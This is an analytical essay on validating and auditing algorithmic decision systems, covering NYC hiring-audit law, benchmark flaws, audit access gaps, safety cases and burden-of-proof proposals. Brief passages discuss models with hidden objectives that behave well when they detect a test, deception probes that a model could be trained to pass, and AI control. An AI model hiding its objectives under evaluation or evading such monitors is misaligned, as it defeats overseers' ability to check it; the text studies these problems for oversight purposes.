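For example, if 180 of an employer's 400 known Black applicants advance (45 percent) and the most successful group advances at 50 percent, the reported impact ratio is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.72, if none advanced, to 1.12, if all did, with the other group's rate held fixed. Gerchick and colleagues found by this method that 70 percent of the impact ratios they could check might fall below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent.

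An employer could narrow the range by also publishing how many of the people with missing information advanced, a number it already has. If 50 of the 100 advanced, the ratio in the example must lie between 0.80 and 1.02, because at most 50 of the 100 can be rejected Black applicants.

Auditors may also pool data from different jobs and employers. Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants apply for warehouse work, and another 1,000 of each apply for finance jobs. A tool advances 600 Black and 400 white applicants for the warehouse, and 200 Black and 400 white applicants for finance. In the pooled data, 40 percent of each group advances, so the ratio of Black to white selection rates is 1. For finance jobs alone, it is 0.5.

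*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Creel et al., 2026) analysed about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions, all screened with tools from the vendor pymetrics. Checking each position separately, it found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions. Those positions received 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. Earlier research had averaged across all the positions a vendor screened for, co-author Sarah Bana says in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026). Dunham notes that US employment law applies position by position, so a pooled audit doesn't answer the legal question.

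### Who publishes and who checks

Employers decide whether their own tools fall under Local Law 144, so when a company has published no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it has broken the law or has no tool that the law covers. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 audit reports. The researchers suspected that employers were withholding unfavourable results, because a published audit that shows bias could help someone sue. The published audits may therefore be another set of records with selective labels. Employers still publish some unfavourable results. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits they collected.

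The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing the law but has done little to enforce it. In 2025 Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action. That December, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in an audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to a Comptroller's newsletter reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025).

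*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells these audits, reports that the department has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department also has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities. Better enforcement should produce more audits, but it won't make them more informative, because a tool that gave random scores would comply with the law just as well.

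*Null Compliance* (2024) uses the term "disparate impact audit" instead of the law's "bias audit" because the audits measure only one type of bias, and only for race and gender. The narrower term would help applicants and employers understand what the audits cover.

### Benchmarks with the same weakness

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, and developers use the scores to support safety certificates and claims of legal compliance. Some benchmarks reward systems that do nothing, much as Local Law 144 rewards random scores. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools. In a test of airline bookings, an agent that took no action passed 38 percent of the tasks, presumably because the right response to some requests is to change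 nothing.

Before trusting a test, auditors can easily check it by running a random score or an agent that does nothing through it. If either does well, a good result on that test is weak evidence that a real system works.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what regulators want to know. Caban cites a study that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies of concern under the EU's AI Act. Almost 93 percent of the relevant coverage concerned false statements or reliability. No question tested whether a system could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. A developer's system could therefore excel on every public benchmark in the study without providing any evidence about those abilities.

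Many agent benchmarks also use a language model to play the customer. In one study that Caban discusses, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer, and results were worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Caban combines such problems in a formula. If 70 percent of validity survives the choice of tasks, 80 percent the simulation and 75 percent the scoring, then at most

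0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

survives overall. Caban calls this a heuristic, and it is best read as a warning. It assumes that the faults are independent, and for the benchmarks he examined, he could not measure the scoring part at all.

### Access and the audit gap

Auditors of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, face a further difficulty, because developers often show them little of the model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that governments now expect evidence that outsiders cannot check. Both work at the AI company Lexsi Labs. They rank access in five levels, adapted from earlier research:

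| Access | What the examiner gets |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Can give the system questions or cases and see its answers |
| Documentation | Also gets descriptions of the design, the training data and the developer's tests |
| Partial internals | Sees some of the calculations inside the model, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on a secured computer |
| Full internals | Gets the complete model, its training data and access to the training process |
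| Embedded state examiners | Inspects the system as a government official with legal powers, as in China |

For each rule i, let Aᵢ be the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes, and Vᵢ the highest level that independent examiners can routinely get. The rule has an audit gap if

Vᵢ < Aᵢ.

Seth and Sankarapu code a rule green if it has no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if closing it would take access that examiners do not have at scale. Of the 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks they reviewed, 16 were amber and three were red. The red entries were the EU AI Act's provisions on human oversight and conformity assessment; California's SB-53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models; and SB-1047, an earlier California bill that never became law. Singapore's framework, which includes the testing toolkit AI Verify,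 was partly green, and a United Nations resolution received no code.

The coding involves judgment beyond the formula. Eight amber entries assume access to outputs only, which outside evaluators routinely have, so the formula would make them green. SB-53 and Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers the most powerful general-purpose models, both assume access to outputs and documentation, yet SB-53 is red and Article 55 is amber. Seth and Sankarapu coded SB-53 red because such evidence can't show that a model has no hidden objectives. But SB-53 requires developers to report how they assessed catastrophic risks. Seth and Sankarapu inferred that such a report would have to rule out hidden objectives to be meaningful.

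They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the primary texts, and they mention four red entries, but their table has three. They describe the coding as partly normative and argue that their main finding holds under reasonable changes to it. The exercise supports the modest conclusion that many rules accept evidence too weak for the strongest claims people might attach to compliance. It is less convincing as a measure of how much access examiners lack.

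### What tests of behaviour can settle

Seth and Sankarapu's central argument does not depend on the coding. They say that testing a system's outputs can show that it has a capability or that its bias is within certain limits, but not that it has no hidden objective. A model that writes a working computer virus during a test has that ability. But a model with a hidden objective of the kind described earlier may behave well whenever it detects a test, so no number of tests can rule one out.

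Outputs are only partly "sufficient" for auditing bias. Auditors can use them to compare selection rates if they know each applicant's group and look at each position separately. But they can't compare error rates, because outcomes are missing for people who were turned down (the selective labels problem), and full access to the model wouldn't supply them. In hiring, lending and bail, auditors can therefore have every level of access in the table and still be unable to validate the system.

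To check for hidden objectives, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept, such as deception, from the model's internal activity. Another is activation patching, in which researchers replace part of that activity and see whether the behaviour changes. Examiners would also compare the model before and after safety training. In one experiment, probes detected 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, if one response in 1,000 is deceptive, about ten of every eleven flags will be false alarms.

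Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection is that such methods could create a new kind of false confidence. A probe may respond to something that merely accompanies deception, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe. They answer that examiners should require several kinds of evidence to agree, and that governments should ask for narrower claims if the methods prove unreliable. However, agreement is weaker evidence when the results share a source, and under their proposal the examiner would reproduce each result with the developer's own code.

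Another objection is that the gap is partly deliberate. Regulators often require good records, testing and incident reports because they know proof is unattainable. Seth and Sankarapu grant this but say that the claims in some rules still go beyond what these measures can deliver. If so, rewriting those claims may be better than demanding deeper access.

The most practical objection for public services comes from research on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model can do whether or not it has hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu reply that control doesn't address what laws often require. But lawmakers can change those requirements. If a benefits office uses a chatbot to draft letters, gives it no access to payments and has a caseworker check every letter, the office needs to know that those two restrictions hold, not what the model's objectives are. An auditor can test both restrictions.

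### Safety cases

Engineers set out such reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Reviewers look for defeaters, facts that would undermine a step in the argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers developed the method for systems that behave predictably and follow a specification, so it needs adapting for AI.

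Suppose an employer whose recruiters read every application wants to add a screening tool that nobody has validated. The employer could claim that the tool will never cause anyone to lose an interview. It could use software permissions, timestamps and interview counts to show that recruiters choose their interviewees before they see any scores, and that the tool can only add people in extra interview slots. A reviewer might raise the defeater that recruiters will read less carefully once they expect the tool to catch good applicants they miss. The employer could check this by giving recruiters some applications they have already judged and seeing whether their choices get worse.

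None of this requires evidence that the scores predict job performance. The employer has made a claim it can support and designed the tool's role to fit that claim. It still can't claim that the tool finds better staff, and it should check whether the extra interviews go mainly to one group.

How much a safety case can establish depends on what people can observe before the decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) call this epistemic access and describe four regimes. If a system exists and engineers can test it fully, they can check the safety claim directly. If it exists but its surroundings are too varied to test in full, they can check part of the claim and must state the remaining doubt. If it is not yet built but resembles earlier systems, reviewers judge the argument against precedent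 and established theory. If it is unlike anything before it, as a superintelligent AI would be, they can judge only the quality of the reasoning.

Licensing authorities routinely decide about systems that nobody has built yet, so a careful decision can be possible without direct tests. But these authorities can draw on mature theory and a record of similar designs. A new hiring tool may resemble many older tools that nobody validated either, so they provide much weaker support.

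A single system can also fall under different regimes for different claims. An auditor can measure a hiring tool's selection rates directly, but can only partly check whether it rejects people who would have done well, even if the auditor can run the tool. Barrett and colleagues recommend making decisions in ways that improve access, such as introducing a system gradually.

They also warn that a safety case can look convincing even when nobody in charge understands it, especially if its writers were rushed or used AI. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict what would change it. They tried this approach on two scenarios but did not test whether it reveals what a decision-maker understands. They add that companies building on general-purpose models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which the leading developers do not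 currently provide.

### When every part works and people are still harmed

A safety case for one tool may miss harm that arises from how the parts of an organisation work together. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that safety is a property of the whole system of people, technology and incentives, drawing on research into disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Boeing, for example, told regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the 737 MAX. The airliner's version had important differences that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed.

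A model in a welfare office might flag a recipient by mistake, leading the office to send a standard letter asking for documents within ten days. The letter arrives late, the phone line is busy, and on day eleven the payment software stops the benefit. The recipient can't pay the rent, even though every part has worked as designed. An audit of the model would record one false positive, but not the lost benefit or the unpaid rent.

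Kroll and colleagues want organisations to treat failure as normal and to rehearse how they will notice it, limit the damage and learn from it. Failure is literally normal in Rotterdam, because most of the people the city investigated had probably received no wrong payment. Whether or not anyone validates the model, the office could reduce the harm from such mistakes by continuing to pay until a caseworker has spoken to the recipient, and by making a stopped payment easy to restart. Someone wrongly flagged would then usually have to talk to a caseworker but would not miss a month's rent.

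This approach has its own evidence problem, because Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons mainly from disasters. Investigators found rushed work, suppressed bad news and ignored warnings, but many organisations that never had a disaster have the same faults, so the cases can't show how much each fault raises the risk. The remedies also need testing. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not genuine, and they say critics need independence, information and real influence over decisions. They also warn that audits and documentation can become rituals that organisations perform without checking whether they reduce harm.

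### What an honest report says

When the evidence doesn't settle a claim, auditors should say so and explain what would settle it. In the example of the 500 applicants, the auditor should report that, among people whose race was known, Black applicants advanced at 90 percent of the rate of the most successful group. But the true figure could be anywhere from 72 to 112 percent, so the report should say that the audit can't determine whether it is above four-fifths. It should also list what the auditor did not examine, such as differences between positions and whether the score predicts job performance.

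Evidence also goes out of date. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes tying each piece of evidence to a specific version and set-up of a system, with an expiry date and a note of how independent the tester was. It keeps the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision to use the system separate, and it never counts an unresolved claim as safe. Srivastava, an independent researcher, states that nobody has yet tested whether this improves decisions. Even so, the separation would prevent a common mistake, in which a manager takes an auditor's failure to find a problem as proof that there isn't one.

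An honest report also has to describe where its numbers came from. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic system and both report 94 percent accuracy. One introduced the system in a randomised rollout, records when clinicians overrule it and watches for changes in its errors. The other let clinicians use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. The first hospital can defend its decision to use the system, while the second has little evidence that patients are better off. If both reports gave only the accuracy figure, readers could not tell which hospital's decision was defensible.

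A favorable report on a narrow question can do more harm than no report, because people stop asking questions. Dunham describes employers who ask a vendor whether its tool has been audited, receive a report that it passed, and move on. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor who wrote that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". They also found an auditor who declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

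Auditors could judge each claim about a tool separately, as supported, contradicted or not settled. For a typical tool audited under Local Law 144, the report would then list the claim that it "selects people who will do the job well" as "not examined", on the same page as the impact ratios.

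## Who must justify the system, and what follows if they cannot

When an auditor reports that a claim is unsettled, someone still has to decide whether the employer may use the tool. That decision depends on who had to produce the missing evidence. This duty is the burden of justification, and whoever has it loses the argument if the evidence is missing.

In the invented court from earlier, the same records lead to different outcomes depending on who has the burden of proof. The tool's precision could be anywhere from 5 to 88 percent, and the law requires at least 25 percent for detention, so neither the court nor the defendants can prove whether the tool meets the threshold. If the burden is on the court, it can't use the flags to detain anyone, but if the burden is on the defendants, they go to jail.

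More generally, suppose the evidence places a quantity between a and b, and the rule requires at least t. The system passes if t ≤ a and fails if t > b, whoever has the burden. But if

a < t ≤ b,

the party with the burden loses.

Who bears the burden of justification also affects how much evidence exists. A city that must justify its welfare model has a reason to pay for random checks. If recipients must first prove harm instead, the city has a reason to avoid those checks. This incentive can produce evidence only where someone could obtain it. When no available data can settle a claim, the burden just determines who bears the consequences of the uncertainty.

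### Permitted until shown harmful, or withheld until shown sound

A regulator who can't tell which systems are sound can let organisations use them until someone shows harm, or hold them back until someone shows that they work. The EU's AI Act combines the two. It bans a few uses, requires advance checks for high-risk systems and leaves most others largely alone. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* traces the advance checks to the legal principles of precaution, which supports acting before harm is certain, and proportionality, which limits the demands to what the risk warrants.

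A simple calculation shows when each default does better. Let p be the share of unsettled systems of some kind that would do more harm than good, H the average net harm of those systems, and B the average net benefit of the rest. Permitting them all is worth (1 − p)B − pH per system, and withholding them all is worth zero, so withholding is better when

p > B / (B + H).

If a bad system does five times as much harm as a good one does good, the regulator should withhold all the systems once more than one in six is bad. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is one in two.

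The calculation treats one person's gain as making up for another's loss, which few people would accept if the loss is a wrongful detention. It also needs a value for p, which the regulator can't get from the data that left each system's validity unsettled. The best available guide to p is the record of similar systems.

### "Against Predictive Optimization"

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines the record of one large class of systems, which use machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then use that prediction to make a decision about the same individual. The paper calls this predictive optimization. One example is a college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades. The definition excludes a college that admits everyone above a fixed test score, because it uses no machine learning, and one whose model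 imitates past admissions officers, because the model copies judgments instead of forecasting an outcome. Rotterdam's model is a borderline case, since it estimated whether a payment was already wrong.

To find examples, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 texts, including news reports, machine-learning papers and descriptions of data-science competitions. They found 47 possible cases and chose eight based on how much the decision matters in a person's life and how widely organisations use the system. They considered only systems still in use with enough documentation to assess. The eight are COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk before trial; Allegheny County's child-maltreatment screening tool; HireVue for hiring; EAB Navigate for predicting school dropout; Upstart for loans; Facebook's suicide prediction; Optum's ImpactPro for identifying patients for extra medical care; and Velogica for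 life insurance.

Developers of such systems commonly promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues set out seven flaws that undermine these promises and argue that better engineering can't easily remove them.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a good intervention | An accurate forecast doesn't show what action would help | A student who will leave school because of a move to another city gains little from dropout prevention |
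| Mismatch between target and goal | The model predicts a stand-in for what people care about | One-year retention stands in for the job performance of flight attendants |
| Distribution shift | The people assessed differ from those in the training data | Some places that use the PSA have less than a tenth of the violent reoffending rate in its training data |
| Limits to prediction | Social outcomes are hard to forecast by any method | A model with two inputs did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
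| Unequal performance | Groups with different outcome rates can't have equal error rates of every kind | COMPAS had unequal false positive rates |
| Lack of contestability | Explaining and reviewing decisions takes the staff time that automation was meant to save | Dutch authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, many of whom had no recourse |
| Strategic behaviour | People adapt to whatever the system rewards | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age |

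Unequal performance is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a risk score means the same thing for everyone: 60 percent of people with a high score reoffend, and 10 percent of people with a low score do. In a group of 1,000 where 400 people reoffend, 600 must have high scores, and 240 of these don't reoffend. That is 40 percent of the group's 600 non-reoffenders. In another group of 1,000, where 200 people reoffend, only 200 have high scores, and 80 of these don't reoffend, which is 10 percent of the group's 800 non-reoffenders. A person who doesn't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to get a high score in the first group as in the second, even though the score is equally reliable for both.

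From these flaws, Wang and colleagues conclude that any such application is "illegitimate by default" unless its developer justifies how it avoids them. They provide a rubric of 27 questions, two to five for each flaw, and would not let a developer without satisfying answers go ahead. Opponents can use the same questions to challenge a system, and would no longer have to prove harm anew for each system.

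Wang and colleagues require more justification from governments than from private firms, and more when people have no alternative provider, when the consequences are severe, or when the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday needs little justification. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including doing without it, would cause other serious harm.

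The evidence gives good reason for suspicion but does not measure p. The eight cases are not a random sample, and the list of seven flaws came from past controversies, so it was likely to fit well-known systems. Wang and colleagues report concrete evidence for 22 of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, and partial or circumstantial evidence for the other 34, some of it from related systems or their own analysis. They attribute much of this difference in evidence to secrecy and a lack of research. Secrecy is a good reason to place the burden on developers, who hold the information, but it isn't evidence that their systems fail.

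### Unlawful until justified

Some legal scholars would write such a presumption into law. *From Transparency to Justification* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2022) proposed a "presumption of unlawfulness" for high-risk models, starting with the largest firms' most troubling practices. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) developed the proposal into a licensing requirement. A provider would have to show that a high-risk system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable before putting it on the market. The public could read the justification or a summary of it.

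The idea builds on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which makes organisations responsible for showing that they handle personal data lawfully. Malgieri and Pasquale read this as a presumption that automated decisions are illegal until the organisation justifies them. But the GDPR generally doesn't require an organisation to get permission before using a system, so a regulator may find a violation only after the system has been running for years.

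Stopping a system after people have come to depend on it can hurt them too. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale consider the decisions warranted but report that many users had come to depend on the services and suffered emotional distress. If a licence had been required, the providers would have had to justify the services before anyone depended on them.

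A licence can also allow one use of a finding and exclude another. Researchers found tiny tremors in the mouse movements of people who later searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. Under the proposal, a health provider could get a licence to use such patterns for early diagnosis and support, while a company that meant to discriminate against the people affected could not. The health provider would still need to do some validation, because searching for information about a disease is weak evidence of having it.

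Malgieri and Pasquale take accuracy to include proof that the algorithm itself produces accurate results. A lender with no repayment records for the people it refused can't prove this for all applicants. If the authority applied the requirement strictly, it would deny the lender a licence, even if the model was sound, until somebody lent to a sample of those people. The proposal doesn't address this case, and Malgieri and Pasquale say that the grounds for denying a licence need more work.

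In 2019 Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a "right to reasonable inferences", which applies to the conclusions organisations draw about people. According to Mukundan and colleagues, it ties the justification of an inference to relevance, acceptability and reliability. If a lender concluded that people who apply at three in the morning are bad with money, it would have to explain why the hour matters to repayment, why it is acceptable to judge people by when they are awake, and how reliable the conclusion is. A lender that had never lent to such people couldn't establish reliability, but the conclusion might also fail on acceptability, which can be judged without repayment data.

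### The Validity Case and a forecast mistaken for character

Mukundan and colleagues build on this idea in their Validity Case, a document that links each claim about people to its evidence and permitted use. Their main example is an employer that wants to reject applicants automatically if a model predicts they will leave within a year. The model did well on people the employer had hired before, and managers describe a low score as evidence of poor diligence.

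This proposal combines three claims: the model forecasts retention, a low score reveals a lack of diligence, and rejecting low scorers improves recruitment. If 60 of 100 low scorers left within a year because the last bus ran before their shift ended, the forecast was good but had nothing to do with diligence. The Validity Case has seven questions, applied here to this employer.

| Question | What the employer would have to explain |
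|---|---|
| What claim will support the decision? | Whether the score is a forecast of retention or a judgment of character |
| Do the observations support that meaning? | How the records distinguish resignation from dismissal, and whose outcomes are missing |
| What could undermine the inference? | Whether working conditions explain who left |
| Why does the evidence apply here? | Why results for past hires should hold for all applicants |
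| What reliance is justified? | Whether automatic rejection does better than alternatives such as a validated work task |
| Who must answer a challenge? | Who is responsible, and who can disregard the score and correct the decision |
| When must reliance change? | Which changes require new evidence, and who can suspend use |

The question about what could undermine the inference has a mathematical side. Mukundan and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts students' performance from a test score X₁ and treats the prediction as a measure of their potential. Performance also depends on the quality of earlier schooling, X₂. Let β₁ and β₂ be the effects of the two in a linear model that includes both, and b₁ the apparent effect of the test score when the university leaves schooling out. Then

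b₁ − β₁ = β₂ Cov(X₁, X₂) / Var(X₁).

If β₂ is 0.5 and schooling quality rises by 0.4 on average for each extra point on the test, each point appears to be worth 0.2 more than it is. The prediction may still be accurate, but part of what the university calls potential is the advantage of having gone to a better school. Turning away a student for lacking that advantage adds to the original disadvantage.

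An assessor who has examined the answers reaches one of four findings about each claim, and each finding requires a response.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning or measure | Reformulate or withdraw it before anyone relies on it |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | Get suitable evidence, narrow the use or withhold it |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, with enforceable limits and monitoring |
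| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | Suspend the use, investigate and reconsider past decisions |

In the hiring example, the employer would have to withdraw the claim about diligence everywhere it appears, including in the reasons it gives applicants and its guidance for managers. It could not reject anyone automatically until it had evidence about the full range of applicants and the effects of rejecting low scorers. The employer might still use the retention forecast for a narrower purpose, such as finding out which shifts cause people to leave, if it justified that use separately.

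The finding of insufficient evidence covers both claims that nobody has tested and claims that nobody can test. Institutions cannot get suitable evidence for untestable claims, so they must narrow or withhold the use. The default is therefore the same as in the licensing proposal, but it applies to each claim separately, so an employer that cannot support its claim about diligence can keep the uses it can support. Mukundan and colleagues would also let institutions run controlled evaluations, with safeguards, before permitting the disputed decisions. Otherwise, requiring evidence before use could prevent anyone from producing that evidence.

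The legal basis comes from the Indian Supreme Court's decision in *Puttaswamy* (2017), in which nine judges unanimously recognised privacy as a fundamental right and connected it to dignity and autonomy. A state measure that interferes with privacy must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate, which involves weighing its benefits against the intrusion. Mukundan and colleagues argue that a benefit that depends on a claim about a person should count only as far as the evidence supports the claim. For example, if a welfare ministry says its model catches dishonest claimants but can show only that it finds incorrect payments, it may count the money recovered as a benefit, but not the detection of dishonesty.

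They also draw on Justice Chandrachud's observation that processing data creates knowledge about people beyond what those people disclosed. A right to correct the file would not help a job applicant who agrees that every date in it is correct but objects to the conclusion that they lack integrity.

The duty to substantiate inferences is the paper's own extension of the judgment. The Court did not rule on it, and a later court could decline to adopt it. Applying the argument to private employers also relies on the state's obligation to protect people from private threats to their privacy. Mukundan and colleagues do not settle how this would be done, but mention sectoral regulation, data protection law and procurement conditions as possibilities.

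### An evidence ladder that rises with the stakes

A full Validity Case would be excessive for a film recommendation. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) proposes five levels of proof and a minimum level for each kind of decision. The levels are tests by the system's makers, validation on historical or simulated cases, an independent audit, a monitored field trial that can be rolled back, and certification with continuing review. The makers' tests or historical validation would be enough for recommendations that users can ignore. A hiring screen would need an audit and a monitored field trial, and a system that decides welfare eligibility or credit limits would need a field trial followed by certification.

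The proposal's levels are easy to understand, and an organisation could publish its current level and its plan for reaching the next. Each level also includes the question of whose lives the evidence covers. During the pandemic, British authorities adjusted teachers' predicted grades using each school's past results. This lowered the grades of many students from less advantaged schools, and public anger forced the authorities to reverse the decision.

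The ladder works less well when evidence is unobtainable, because it assumes that a system can always reach the next level. In its hiring example, the audit reports false negative rates by group, which nobody can calculate without outcomes for the rejected applicants. The six-month pilot pauses the tool if any group's selection rate stays below a threshold for two weeks, but a tool that gave random scores would probably never trigger the pause. At the top level, the ladder lists what certification leaves unknown as "Not applicable", although a certificate can't supply outcomes that nobody observed. Organisations could still use the ladder to decide how hard to look for evidence, provided that they publish a list of unsettled claims with each level.

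### What the human alternative has to prove

Strict demands on AI can seem unfair when nobody has validated the people it would replace. The hypothetical court's judges made between 90 and 490 mistakes, and no record shows the exact number. Requiring proof only of new methods protects old ones, however bad they are. If the court has to withhold an AI tool because it is unproven, it goes back to relying on judges who are also unproven.

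Mukundan and colleagues agree that human procedures, including interviews and work samples, need equivalent scrutiny. There is still some reason to hold a model to a higher standard. Caseworkers have different habits, so a person one caseworker misjudges may do better with another, while a single model makes the same mistake about everyone like that person. Wang and colleagues add that people who decide by judgment can keep arguing about what is fair, whereas a model applies one answer everywhere. However, differences among caseworkers don't help when they all share a prejudice.

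The justification an alternative needs also depends on whether it relies on a prediction. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model, which is often to apply fixed priority categories. They cite research on housing vouchers, where the categories reflected a loose mix of aims, such as rewarding people thought to deserve help, favouring local ties and meeting health needs. A city council can defend putting families with children first as a choice about values, without predicting anything about a particular family. A lottery among qualified applicants, which Wang and colleagues suggest for scarce places, requires no prediction either. These are reasonable fallbacks when nobody can support a prediction, though organised groups can push their own categories up the list. But a judge's hunch that a defendant is dangerous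 is a prediction, and the judge should have to justify it as one.

### Lost benefits, small firms and empty templates

Withholding a useful system harms people whom nobody can identify. Liu and colleagues mention sepsis warning systems that, unlike Epic's, seem to have helped. Some led to more treatment, and deaths fell after a hospital introduced another. Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence, but more patients might have died if a regulator had insisted on something better. The exception for controlled evaluations addresses much of this objection, because some patients get the system while researchers find out whether it works.

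When no feasible study could settle the claim, the regulator has to compare the harm each system's mistakes could do. A school that wrongly offers tutoring wastes a few hours of a teacher's time, while someone may lose their home if a welfare office wrongly stops a payment. It makes sense to permit the tutoring model but not let the welfare model stop payments, even if the evidence for the two is equally poor.

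Demands for proof also favour large firms. A $500,000 study costs a vendor 50 cents per applicant if it screens a million people, and $50 if it screens 10,000. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest starting with large providers, for example those whose systems affect more than a million people. But they concede that a start-up's system for scoring students can be as dangerous as a large company's, so they would rather give small firms lighter duties than exempt them. *The Evidence Ladder* suggests shared templates and pooled test suites, which would spread the cost. Neither helps much when the missing evidence is local, such as how a particular county's defendants behave. The county would need public money or a partner to gather that evidence.

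Large firms have a second advantage, because whoever must produce the evidence also chooses much of what the regulator reads. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to US agencies, describes earlier warnings of "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. A regulator that places the burden on companies therefore needs some evidence from other sources, and staff who can understand what companies submit. Malgieri and Pasquale note that licence fees could help pay for them.

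An organisation can also fill in a template without thinking. Mukundan and colleagues say that a completed Validity Case "provides no assurance" by itself, and that reviewers need expertise, independence, access to the evidence and time. Nobody has yet shown that the method leads to better decisions. A regulator could start testing this by giving its assessors a well-written Validity Case for a hiring tool that, unknown to them, produces random scores. If they approve the tool, the document is adding paperwork without adding protection.

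### Must governments prove harm before they regulate?

If a company must justify its system, perhaps a government should have to justify restricting it. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says governments face an "evidence dilemma". They may impose useless or unnecessary rules if they act early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for stronger evidence.

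Both politicians and researchers have called for waiting for evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB-1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that policymakers should make heavy commitments only if the evidence for the risks meets a high standard.

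Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that setting too high a standard of evidence makes the evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers study what is easy to measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before the launch that destroyed it, but at 95 percent confidence, nine straight successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent. Companies also have a reason not to write down what they know. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later implicate them in court.

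Casper and colleagues' solution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, while process rules govern how they do it, as labelling requirements do for food. Ignorance about a system can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but it is also a reason to adopt process rules that would reduce it. They list 15 such measures, mostly for developers of the most advanced models, including registration, independent risk assessments, monitoring reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. None of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed in February 2025 fully required independent risk assessments. A comparable rule for a welfare office might require it to record every override and check some recipients at random.

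The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Bommasani's group also called for registration, outside testing and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues object that the group did not say how regulators should achieve these. They also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics, quoting a former tobacco research chief: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." They point out that five of the group's 17 authors had undisclosed industry ties. Readers should know about these ties, but they don't make the group's argument wrong, and companies that want to delay a rule can misuse a sound demand for evidence as easily as an unsound one. Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the cost of unneeded paperwork "practically negligible", at least for a small vendor or a county office.

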